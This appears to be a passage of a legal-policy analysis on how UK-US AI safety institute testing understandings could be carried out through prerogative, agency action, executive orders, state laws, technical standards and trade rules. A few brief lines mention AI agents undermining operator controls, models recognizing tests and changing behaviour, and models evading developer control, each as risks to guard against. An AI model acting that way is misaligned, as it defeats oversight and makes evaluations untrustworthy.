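The royal prerogative leaves British ministers at least as free to negotiate as the President is, but the courts limit its domestic effect more strictly. Judges declared in the *Case of Proclamations* (1610) that the King could not create a new offense by proclamation, and they have applied the same principle to foreign relations. In *The Parlement Belge* (1879), the government had promised Belgium that its mail ships would have the immunities of warships. A judge held that this promise could not stop the owners of a British tug from suing after a collision. The Court of Appeal later reversed his decision for a different reason, but lawyers still cite him on this point, and *Miller* rests on the same principle.

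The UK therefore has no equivalent of the scale of deference for understandings that would change private rights. UK courts are often reluctant to second-guess ministers on what foreign policy requires, but that reluctance does not give ministers power to change the law. Parliament can, however, attach legal consequences to what ministers do abroad. For example, if a statute required developers to use any testing method that AISI agreed with a foreign partner, AISI's agreement to clause B would affect developers through that statute.

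Ministers also can't use an international arrangement to take away a right granted under a statute. Laker Airways had a licence under an Act of Parliament to run a low-fare service between London and New York, but it also needed the government to designate it under an air services agreement with the United States. The government tried to withdraw the designation, which would have made the licence useless. In *Laker Airways v. Department of Trade* (1977), the Court of Appeal held that ministers could not use the prerogative in this way. On the same reasoning, if Parliament gave developers a right to release a model after a set period of testing, DSIT could not use a memorandum with CAISI to make them wait longer.

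## Carrying out an understanding through US agency action

A memorandum between CAISI and AISI changes nothing for American companies until a US agency acts on it. That action can range from instructing the agency's own staff to issuing a regulation that companies must obey. Less formal measures need little legal authority and take weeks or months, but they bind few people or none.

| Route | Authority the agency needs | Whom it binds | Usual speed | How someone can challenge it |
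|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal practice | Its general statutory functions | Its own staff | Days or weeks | Hard to do unless the practice injures somebody |
| Published guidance | A power to advise or develop standards | Nobody | Months | By showing that officials treat it as binding |
| Agreement with a developer | A power to make such agreements | The agency and that developer | However long negotiation takes | A contract claim, or a suit to stop a disclosure |
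| Procurement terms | The procurement statutes | Companies that want the contract | Weeks for one contract, often over a year for a government-wide clause | A bid protest, or a suit against the clause |
| Executive order | A statute or the President's constitutional powers | Federal officials | Immediate once signed | A suit against the officials who carry it out |
| Binding rule | A statute that lets the agency regulate the subject | Everyone within the rule's scope | Often more than a year | A suit under the Administrative Procedure Act |

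### Internal practice and published guidance

CAISI's director can carry out clause B, the common testing method, by telling staff to use it in their next evaluation. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies adopt rules about their own procedure and practice without public comment and drop them just as quickly, which suits a method that scientists are still revising.

An agency that lawfully skips public comment can still lose in court on other grounds. In August 2026 a federal judge struck down a State Department policy that stopped immigrant visas for people from listed countries. The news outlet KQ2 reported that the judge agreed with the government that the policy did not need public comment. Unlike the visa policy, which hurt identifiable applicants, a method that CAISI uses in its own laboratory does not restrict anyone.

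Guidance reaches further because outsiders can adopt it. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent undermines its operator's controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include confirming containment before the agent resumes work and notifying the government. If AISI wanted American companies to know about the common method in clause B, it could ask CAISI to publish the method as voluntary guidance.

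NIST often asks for comments on guidance though the law does not require it. Its draft on measuring how much a model adds to what a user can do is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's news page. Guidance can also shape an understanding before the institutes reach it. NIST says the Network's consensus on evaluation practices reflects much of CAISI's work, including an earlier draft guide.

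The legal risk arises when officials enforce guidance as if it were a regulation. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside an environmental guidance document because the agency treated it as binding without notice and comment. NIST has no enforcement powers, so it could hardly create this risk alone. But if the Commerce Department's export-control bureau began refusing licenses to developers that had not followed NIST's method, a developer could argue that the guidance had become a rule.

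### Agreements with developers and the confidentiality of test results

CAISI's agreements with developers are the most practical way to carry out clause C, which provides for 30 days' access before release, because a company can promise access on any terms it accepts. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, provided for access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. They did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and they did not cover every leading developer. According to NIST, by the time CAISI announced further agreements in May 2026, it had renegotiated its existing partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A change in US policy can therefore alter the agreements a foreign partner relies on.

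The legal form of these agreements affects clause A (sharing test results within 14 days), but NIST's announcement does not specify it. One form NIST can use is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) under the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986. CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit. The statute forbids the agency to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the other party. It also lets the agency protect certain results of the joint research from disclosure for up to five years. So even a score that CAISI calculated itself might be confidential.

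The Trade Secrets Act applies whatever form the agreement takes. An employee who violates the Act faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Act. But they can ask a court to review the disclosure under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer that learned of a planned transfer to AISI could try to stop it. If the transfer had already happened, the developer might claim damages for breach of contract. It might also claim compensation for a taking of property, because the Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government can take a trade secret by disclosing it after promising confidentiality.

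The developer's consent solves most of this. CAISI and the developer could write:

- CAISI may share the results of its tests of the Developer's models with the UK AI Security Institute, provided that the Institute has agreed in writing to keep them confidential and to use them only for evaluating AI models.

Developers have accepted cooperation of this kind before. When NIST announced its first agreements with developers in August 2024, it planned to work closely with the British institute in giving them feedback. In November 2024 the two institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

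CAISI lets evaluators from across the US government take part in its tests through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. A company that accepts this has not agreed to let a foreign government see its results, so CAISI needs further consent to share them abroad. The company will also want to know whether the results would stay confidential in Britain. Britain's Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for commercial secrets and for information that another state supplied in confidence, but both are subject to a public interest test, so AISI cannot promise that the results will stay secret.

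Clause A would work better if it separated the material by sensitivity. CAISI could send AISI its methods and any published scores at once, relying only on its internal practice. The 14-day period could then apply to unpublished results that the developer has agreed to release, and the clause could exclude classified results.

### Procurement terms

A federal agency can also put a testing requirement in its contracts. CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, to support evaluations when agencies acquire models for USAi, a shared platform. If those agencies required the common method, clause B would matter commercially. They could also make 30 days' access a condition of sale, which would give clause C some force against a company that wanted the business.

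A procurement condition has to concern the purchase. Federal law lets the President set policies for economical and efficient procurement, and several appeals courts held that this power did not allow President Biden to require vaccination for contractors' employees. A requirement to test a model before officials use it is much closer to ordinary purchasing. A term requiring the seller to let AISI test the model would be harder to defend, since a British test is of little use to an American buyer unless CAISI relies on the result.

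The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from notice and comment, but a separate statute normally requires agencies to publish significant new procurement policies for comment 60 days before they take effect. A bidder can protest the terms of a tender to GAO, which has 100 days to decide. A developer that does not need federal customers can choose not to bid.

### Executive Order 14409

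Unlike a memorandum between two institutes, an executive order can direct many agencies at once. Executive Order 14409, the US text closest to clause C, gave officials 60 days to design its voluntary framework. Trump cited the Constitution and laws in general as authority for the order, but no particular statute.

The Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) lead the work on new models. They consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, and develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models." The order's text in the Federal Register does not include NIST among the bodies the NSA must consult on that decision. AISI and CAISI could therefore agree on a common method under clause B while the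 NSA used a different, secret one to decide which models are covered.

A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. It then gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" that will get access next, to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

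The order does not mention foreign institutes, but it does not define "trusted partner" either, so its wording would let the government and a developer choose AISI. If they did not, the confidentiality terms could prevent American officials from passing on what they learned. The White House appears to want American officials to test first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

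The White House planned to discuss the finished framework with companies on 4 August 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Neither the government nor the company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that the company took part, although OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model, as CBS News later reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to obtain the framework. It complained that the public did not know how companies were selected or what legal authority supported the reviews, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The parties to the lawsuit reached an agreement in September, but in November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration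 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published benchmark of hacking skill could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy about how partners are selected is harder to justify. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch its errors. She proposes that federally funded research centers assess the benchmark and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. With published criteria, foreign institutes could at least find out whether they were eligible.

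The order would be difficult to challenge in court. The President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger normally has to sue the officials who carry out his instructions. A company that joins a voluntary scheme has few grounds to sue, and one that stays out breaks no law. But if officials threatened a company with export restrictions or lost contracts for refusing, it could argue that the review had become the kind of compulsory scheme that the order disclaims.

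An executive order is also easy to undo. President Biden's order on AI, the basis for several earlier testing duties, lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2026 order relies on money Congress has already appropriated, so its funding is uncertain too.

In September 2026 the White House reached a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies later agreed to appoint an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report that cites Reuters. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, but a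 company that publicly misstated its compliance might face an action for deceptive practices under consumer-protection law. A public commitment to give AISI access could have the same limited legal force.

### Binding rules and public comment

Only a binding rule could require every developer to comply with clause C, and neither CAISI nor NIST has the power to make one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, came closest to making one. In September 2024 it proposed to make developers of the largest models report regularly to the government, including on the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial capacity for national defense. BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for it. Even that rule would not have required developers to give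 government testers 30 days' access.

To make a binding rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal and its legal basis, gives the public time to comment, and responds to significant objections in the final version. The rule usually cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication. The public can then ask a court to set it aside on the grounds that the agency skipped a step, exceeded its statutory authority or reasoned badly.

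These suits often succeed. *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'* (Claussen and Meyer 2025) reports that courts set aside agency action in 192 of 246 challenges, or 78 percent, during the first Trump administration. That rate explains why agencies look for ways around the procedure, but it does not show how an ordinary technical rule would fare, because it covers only contested actions of one administration.

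### The foreign-affairs exemption

An agency may be able to avoid notice and comment under section 553(a)(1) of title 5 of the US Code, which exempts a rule to the extent that it involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States." The courts have read this exemption too narrowly for a rule to qualify automatically because it carries out an understanding with Britain, and they disagree about how to apply it. *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception* quotes a trade court's remark from 1984 that the meaning of the statutory phrase "is hardly clear."

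Courts in Washington, D.C., apply the foreign-affairs exemption only if a rule "clearly and directly" involves a foreign-affairs function, according to guidance from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. Trump* (2020), the government had barred most migrants from asylum if they reached the southern border without first seeking protection in a country they had crossed. It argued that the rule would help its negotiations with Mexico and other countries. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that an indirect benefit to negotiations was not enough to qualify for the exemption, and vacated the rule.

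In *E.B. v. Department of State* (2022), a U.S. District Court applied the same test and struck down a rule requiring people to hold a passport before entering the annual lottery for immigrant visas. Two of the plaintiffs, according to the court, could not afford a passport just to apply. The court refused to apply the exemption even though the rule came from the State Department, the US foreign ministry, and concerned foreigners abroad.

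Some other federal courts ask whether public comment would have "definitely undesirable international consequences." In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), an appeals court in New York accepted that it would. The case concerned a program, created after the attacks of September 2001, that required men from certain countries to register with the government. Public debate about which countries to include could have revealed intelligence and offended their governments. Under this test the agency has to identify the harm, which would be hard to do if it were asking American developers to comment on a testing method that the Network had already published.

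The best precedent for an agency carrying out a foreign agreement is *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. Peña* (1994). The United States and Mexico had agreed to recognize each other's commercial driving licenses, and American regulators changed their rules without first taking comments. The appeals court in Washington applied the exemption because the new rule only carried out the agreement. An agency could cite *Peña* for a rule that copied clause B word for word, but its position would be weaker because the memorandum commits neither government to adopt any rule. Its position would weaken further as it added details of its own, because the rule would then do more than carry out the memorandum.

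In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to widen the exemption. The State Department (2025) published his determination that "all efforts, conducted by any agency of the federal government," to control the movement of people, goods, services, data or technology across the country's borders are a foreign-affairs function. Read literally, the determination would cover limits on sending model weights abroad. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the wording reached far beyond the State Department's own work.

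Rubio's determination does not bind the courts. Claussen and Meyer expected judges to keep reading the exemption narrowly, particularly after *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A trade lawyer in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) imagined a judge replying that the decision was the judge's to make. The same article noted that the Export Control Reform Act already exempts export-control rules from the usual procedure. The determination could therefore matter more for BIS's separate rules on foreign information and communications technology.

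A later case supports the skeptics, though it concerns immigration. In June 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee that the administration had imposed on employers' petitions for skilled workers' visas. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that the court found the agencies had broken the notice-and-comment requirements and exceeded their powers. The fee was part of an effort to control entry into the country, which Rubio's wording covers, but the court still applied those requirements. The judge soon suspended the ruling to let the government ask an appeals court for a longer stay, according to Thompson Hine's *Federal Court Strikes Down $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

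The exemption would do little to help carry out the sample clauses, even on Rubio's reading. CAISI needs no public comment to send results under clause A or to change its own methods under clause B. Clause C concerns what developers do before releasing a model in the United States, and a rule requiring access would apply even if the model never left the country. An agency that relied on the exemption for such a rule would save perhaps a year, but a court could set aside the whole rule.

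The exemption removes the duties to publish a proposal and take comments, but the agency would still have to defend its statutory authority and its reasoning.

### Decisions the agency must make itself

A US rule that required developers to use "the method adopted by the Network, as amended" would be legally risky, though a foreign partner might prefer that wording. The risk arises because Congress gives a power to a particular agency and expects that agency to exercise that power itself.

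*Defenders of Wildlife v. Gutierrez* (2008) concerned shipping lanes off the Atlantic coast, where ships sometimes struck and killed endangered right whales. Environmental groups argued that the Coast Guard should have considered the whales when it set the lanes. The Coast Guard replied that the decisions belonged to the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body that adopts such lanes. The appeals court in Washington disagreed, because Congress had given the responsibility to the Coast Guard and nothing in the statute allowed it to hand this over to an international body.

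The same court had applied the rule against passing statutory powers to outsiders in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), where it distinguished outsiders from an agency's own subordinates. Outsiders may still give an agency facts and advice, so the Network could recommend a method.

A related danger is that a US rule might give an outside body a veto. Galbraith and Zaring cited a 2013 decision about railroad standards in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., objected that Congress had given a private entity "an effective veto" over government action. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2015 because it regarded the entity, the passenger railroad Amtrak, as part of the government for this purpose. A rule that let AISI block an American release would invite the same objection, and the Supreme Court's reasoning would not answer it because a foreign institute is not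 part of the US government.

The safest wording names a dated edition, such as "the Network's method of February 2026." The Office of the Federal Register requires this when an agency incorporates an outside document into a regulation, and later versions do not apply automatically. If the Network revised its method, the agency would have to decide whether to adopt the new version, usually after another round of comments. Foreign partners may find this slow, but it protects American developers from changes that no American official has approved.

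The agency must also take those comments seriously. Under *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), a court will disqualify an official from making a rule only on clear evidence of an "unalterably closed mind." Negotiating a common method and defending it in public would fall far short of that standard. The Supreme Court went further in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). It refused to invalidate a rule over claims that the agencies had not been open-minded enough when they took comments, and asked instead whether they had followed the steps Congress required.

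One of those steps is to consider significant comments and explain the response to them. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the EPA had probably failed to answer a serious objection. If a developer showed that the common method gave misleading results for a new kind of model, an agency could not just reply that it had promised Britain to use that method. It would have to explain why the method was still sound, or why using the same method as its partners was worth the loss of accuracy.

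British and EU law contain similar principles. A British minister with statutory discretion must not bind himself to follow someone else's decision. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Moseley* (2014) that any consultation must begin while the proposal can still change. The EU's Court of Justice has limited the transfer of discretionary powers to outside bodies since *Meroni* (1958).

### Basel and Wassenaar

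In July 1988 the Basel Committee agreed on the Basel Accord, a non-binding understanding that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. US regulators already had statutory power to set capital levels, so they could turn the Accord into binding rules without new legislation. They did so in January 1989, after notice and comment.

Maximilian Feldman examined that process in *The Domestic Implementation of International Regulations* (2013). He identified six contested issues and found that, although the regulators had complied with the formal procedure, the comments had not led them to depart from the Accord on any of these issues in the final rules.

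The regulators may still have considered the public's comments. They had published their proposal early in 1988, while the Committee was still working from a draft, so they could have raised some of the objections in Basel. They may also have found the objections unconvincing. But the Accord was meant to make banks in different countries compete under similar rules, and each American exception would have weakened it. Once the Committee had settled the text, a commenter who asked the regulators to change the domestic rule was also asking them to reopen an agreement with the other members.

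The Wassenaar Arrangement produced the opposite result. Its members coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, and its texts leave each government to apply the controls through its own law. In December 2013, its 41 members added software and technology connected with "intrusion software," which can defeat a computer's protections. They aimed to restrict the sale of surveillance tools to repressive governments.

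BIS published a proposed rule in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Security researchers and companies warned that the rule would also cover their defensive work, which often requires them to send samples of malicious code or details of unrepaired flaws to colleagues abroad. Google predicted that it might need thousands of export licenses. More than 100 members of Congress also criticized the rule. BIS did not have to ask for comments, because export rules were already exempt from the usual rulemaking procedure.

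The administration concluded that redrafting the American rule alone would not fix the problem, so it went back to the other members. In December 2017 they agreed on narrower wording that excluded technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS issued its rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original understanding, and added a further licensing exception for developers and researchers. By then some partners, including the EU, had long been applying controls based on the 2013 text.

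Several things could explain the difference. The intrusion-software controls threatened work that the government wanted to encourage, and their critics had strong support in Congress. BIS had also not yet put its rule into force, so it could wait while diplomats renegotiated. Two cases are too few to show which mattered most, but in both the outcome depended heavily on when the agency heard from the people who would have to comply. The main chance to change the Basel text came before the Committee settled it, and critics of the Wassenaar controls got a second chance only because the United States was willing to delay.

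The institutes would be sensible to publish a draft of any common method before the Network adopts it, especially if a regulator may later make it compulsory. Developers could then point out a flaw while fixing it still only required editing a technical paper. The understanding should let each institute depart from the method after domestic consultation, provided it promptly explains why to its partners. An American agency could then change its rule in response to a good comment without having to either go against the understanding or disregard its rulemaking record.

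## Carrying out an understanding through legislation and technical standards

A legislature can impose a duty on every developer, which CAISI and AISI cannot do, and it can take the content of that duty from a non-binding text. It can copy the text into a statute, have the statute incorporate the text as governments revise it, or require companies to take account of recognized standards and explain how they do so. This choice largely determines whether the legislature, the officials who revise the text, or the companies control the rule afterwards.

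### Copying the text into a statute

A text copied into a statute has the force of that statute, and later changes to the original have no effect until the legislature acts again. The EU did this with the Kimberley Process, an international scheme to keep diamonds that finance rebel wars out of the legitimate trade. It attached the scheme to a 2002 regulation as an annex, and the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008) is that annex as it stood in May 2008.

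A legislature could easily copy Clause C, on 30 days' access before release, into a statute. It would change "The institutes expect developers to give them access" to "developers shall give CAISI access," add a penalty, and define which developers it meant. Clause B, the common testing method, would be much harder to copy because the method is a technical document that scientists are still changing. If a legislature copied it in 2026, the law might leave companies using an outdated test in 2029.

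A numerical threshold in a law can go out of date. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but a developer may later reach the same capabilities with less computing power. The legislature foresaw this and told the state's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, partly in light of "widely accepted national and international standards," but the department can only recommend changes. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law as hard to update and argues that a federal law should let agencies set standards and hold companies to them.

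### Following a text as it changes: the Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme began on 1 January 2003. Its participants trade rough diamonds only with one another, and every international shipment needs a certificate that the diamonds are conflict-free. No treaty requires this. IMPACT (2018), a Canadian organization that works on the minerals trade, explains that a country that joins makes a political commitment to pass laws meeting the scheme's minimum standards. Those laws then make the standards binding on traders. The scheme lists national legislation among its requirements, whereas the AI institutes' understandings contain no request that members legislate.

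The U.S. *Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003) requires the President to prohibit the import or export of any rough diamond that has not been "controlled through the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme." Anyone who breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and a willful offender can go to prison for up to ten years. As Galbraith and Zaring point out, Congress rarely passes a statute specifically to carry out a soft law agreement.

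In the Act, Congress defined the scheme as the standards and procedures in a document of November 2002, rather than ordering the government to follow whatever the participants later agreed. The President can set out the details in regulations, or accept another system that he finds substantially meets those standards. The Secretary of State identifies the participating countries, so a vote abroad to admit a new member does not by itself give that country access to the American market.

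In *Statement on Signing the Clean Diamond Trade Act*, President Bush (2003) accepted that he could issue regulations consistent with later changes to the scheme, but wrote that under the Constitution he could not be bound to follow such changes without further legislation. His executive order of July 2003 went further and excluded every change made after 25 April 2003, the day he signed the Act. He reported this cut-off to Congress without explaining it in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Executive Order* (Bush, 2003). The American version of the scheme was therefore fixed almost from the start, although the statute allowed updates.

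Section 15 of the Act raises a more serious problem. A ban on trade with non-participants treats members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) unequally, so the participants sought a waiver of WTO rules. Section 15 allowed the Act to take effect, and stay in effect, only while the President certified that a WTO waiver or a binding decision of the UN Security Council was in force. Read literally, this lets other WTO members suspend an American criminal statute by declining to renew a waiver. President Bush saw "a serious question" of whether Congress had unconstitutionally delegated legislative power to international bodies. He avoided it by reading the section as giving him broad discretion over when to issue or withdraw a certification.

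Galbraith and Zaring think the trigger is probably constitutional, though they accept that this is debatable. They argue that treaties are also part of American law, and a foreign party can often end them. They also cite an extradition statute of 1848 that would remain in force only while the United States had an extradition treaty with a foreign government. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court upheld a similar law, which revived a ban on trade with Britain if France stopped violating American neutral commerce and Britain did not.

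These precedents make section 15 easier to defend, because Congress wrote the prohibition and the foreign decision determines only whether it applies. They give much less support to a statute that required developers to test with "the Network's method as revised from time to time," because officials of ten governments would then decide what an American duty requires. The broader tolerance for delegation in foreign affairs might help such a statute, but Bush's objection to future changes would apply fully.

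The trigger also causes practical uncertainty. Notes to the U.S. Code's *Clean Diamond Trade* chapter list a presidential certification covering the period to the end of 2006. The next one listed was made in October 2009 and covered the period back to 2003. The last WTO waiver listed ran until 31 December 2024, and Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) shows a request for another extension on the WTO General Council's agenda that month. A lawyer therefore has to check WTO records and presidential papers before advising a client whether the statute applies.

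A statute that follows an international text can also stay unchanged because the participants cannot agree to update the text. In November 2025 the Kimberley Process participants failed for the third year running to agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025). The EU wanted the definition to cover widespread violence by states. In EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from its diplomatic service, the EU also regretted that the meeting could not discuss Russian diamonds. The EU and the United States had already banned those diamonds through separate sanctions. The Kimberley Process has 86 member countries. The Network is much smaller, but its members also disagree about the purpose of their work.

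An American statute on AI testing could borrow the Act's more flexible definition by specifying a dated edition of the Network's method, or any other method the Secretary of Commerce found to meet substantially the same standards. The Secretary could then accept an improved edition without waiting for Congress, and an American official would be responsible for the decision.

### Requiring companies to take account of standards

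SB 53 leaves the choice of testing method to the developer. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer," meaning one that has trained a model above the computing threshold and has annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes its approach to ten subjects, beginning with "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices."

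A company can describe its approach to a standard without adopting it, so it would probably satisfy this part of the law by writing that it had considered the Network's practices and preferred its own. But a company that writes "we follow the Network's practices" has to follow them, because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each of the company's failures to comply with its own framework. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A non-binding international text can thus become enforceable in California if a company chooses to promise compliance with it.

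SB 53 uses a similar mechanism for reporting serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal document, but violates state law if it later fails to meet that document's standards. Voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company in this way. A text from the Network could qualify only if it dealt with incident reporting and a federal agency first adopted it as guidance.

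SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If CAISI's testing agreement required a company to keep a result secret and SB 53 required it to publish a summary, the agreement would prevail. A drafter who wants test results to reach the public should therefore check the terms of CAISI's agreements as well as the state law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). ARI had praised the original for requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The replacement text, printed by the New York State Senate (2026), omits those duties and copies much of California's wording.

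The new version is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" national and international standards, so a vague sentence about considering them is less likely to be enough. Repeated violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million each. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the act, including further reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably require developers to disclose whether they had followed the Network's practices, but it probably could not require developers to follow them, because the additional powers listed in the act concern information. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) describes a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. This would give a Network method a much clearer way into New York law, but the bill,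 introduced in May 2026, was still in committee.

Federal law could preempt both state laws. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the laws could be prime targets for a challenge by the Trump administration.

### The Network's practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document in 2026, around the time its members met in Seoul. The 20-page *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises third-party evaluators, which are organizations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers tests that software can grade, often using another language model.

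The document advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, and then to try different prompts and settings until the model performs at the level they need to measure. This process is called capability elicitation. Evaluators who adjust prompts on the questions used for the final score may overestimate the model, so the document recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for early experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the total for adjusting the prompts, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb, according to a footnote.

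Evaluators should compare an AI judge's scores with human scores, keep full logs, and report how uncertain the results are. They should look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online, and for signs that a model has recognized the test and changed its behavior.

The document has no disclaimer of legal effect, but one is hardly necessary because the members do not promise each other anything in it. They advise evaluators, almost always with the word "should." AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as guidance that complements existing publications, especially a guide by NIST.

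The limits on its scope matter more in practice. The document does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes AI agents, adversarial testing of safeguards, models' tendencies to behave in particular ways, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. In February 2026 UK AISI listed several basic questions that remain open, including what evaluators should prioritize when money and staff are short, which the practice document still does not settle.

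The document is more naturally read as relevant expert guidance but not yet an international standard. This is uncertain because neither California nor New York defines "international standards" in its law. The document is presented as best practice, and the Network is not an established standards organization. On the other hand, institutes from ten members produced it, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally. "Industry-consensus best practices" does not fit well either, because government bodies wrote the document, although industry leaders attended the Seoul meeting.

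A cautious developer would mention the document in its framework anyway, since it can explain its approach in a paragraph. The classification has limited consequences because neither law requires a company to adopt the standards that the company discusses. The document also omits much of what the state laws cover. Both laws define catastrophic risk to include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developers' control. To study those risks, evaluators would normally need tests of agents and tests of models' tendencies, and the Network has left both for other documents.

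### World trade rules on international standards

"International standard" has a more precise meaning in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which limits product rules that obstruct trade. Under Article 2.4, a government must base mandatory technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. If a regulation follows such a standard and has a legitimate aim, Article 2.5 presumes that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If the Network's document qualified as an international standard, its members and other WTO governments might have to base any mandatory rules for model testing on it.

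The agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is more likely to be a service. The agreement is more likely to apply to a rule on robots or devices that contain a model. The WTO's agreement on services also refers to international standards, but likewise only to those of organizations open to all WTO members.

Under the goods agreement, an international standard must come from a body that has recognized activities in standardization and whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2000 the WTO's committee on technical barriers adopted six principles for developing such standards: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and attention to the needs of developing countries.

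The leading case on openness is *US-Tuna II* (2012). The United States had stricter conditions for labeling tuna "dolphin-safe" than a regional conservation agreement to which it and Mexico both belonged. Mexico argued that the United States should have used the agreement's definition, and a WTO panel accepted that this definition was an international standard. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the agreement was not open to all WTO members. New countries could join only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them, and the Appellate Body did not accept that the invitation was a formality.

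In the same decision, the Appellate Body used the committee's six principles to interpret the agreement because it regarded them as a later agreement between the parties on its meaning. Like the memorandum in the Heathrow arbitration, the principles were not a treaty but helped to interpret one.

The Network would very probably fail the openness test. It has ten members, while the WTO has more than 160, and the founders did not invite every country to apply. The Kimberley scheme, by contrast, offers participation "on a global, non-discriminatory basis." The Network does better on transparency because it has published the document, but the WTO principle also calls for an opportunity to comment on drafts. Kenya is its only developing-country member on most definitions, so the Network has a weak basis for claiming to have considered developing countries' needs.

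Governments can still use a document that fails the test, but Article 2.4 does not require them to, and their rules get no presumption in their favor for following it. If the members want that status, they could submit a mature method to the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations with broad national membership. This often takes about three years and would give China and the major developers a say in the text. It would be better to wait if the method may change several times in that period.

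### Where Network methods could enter EU law

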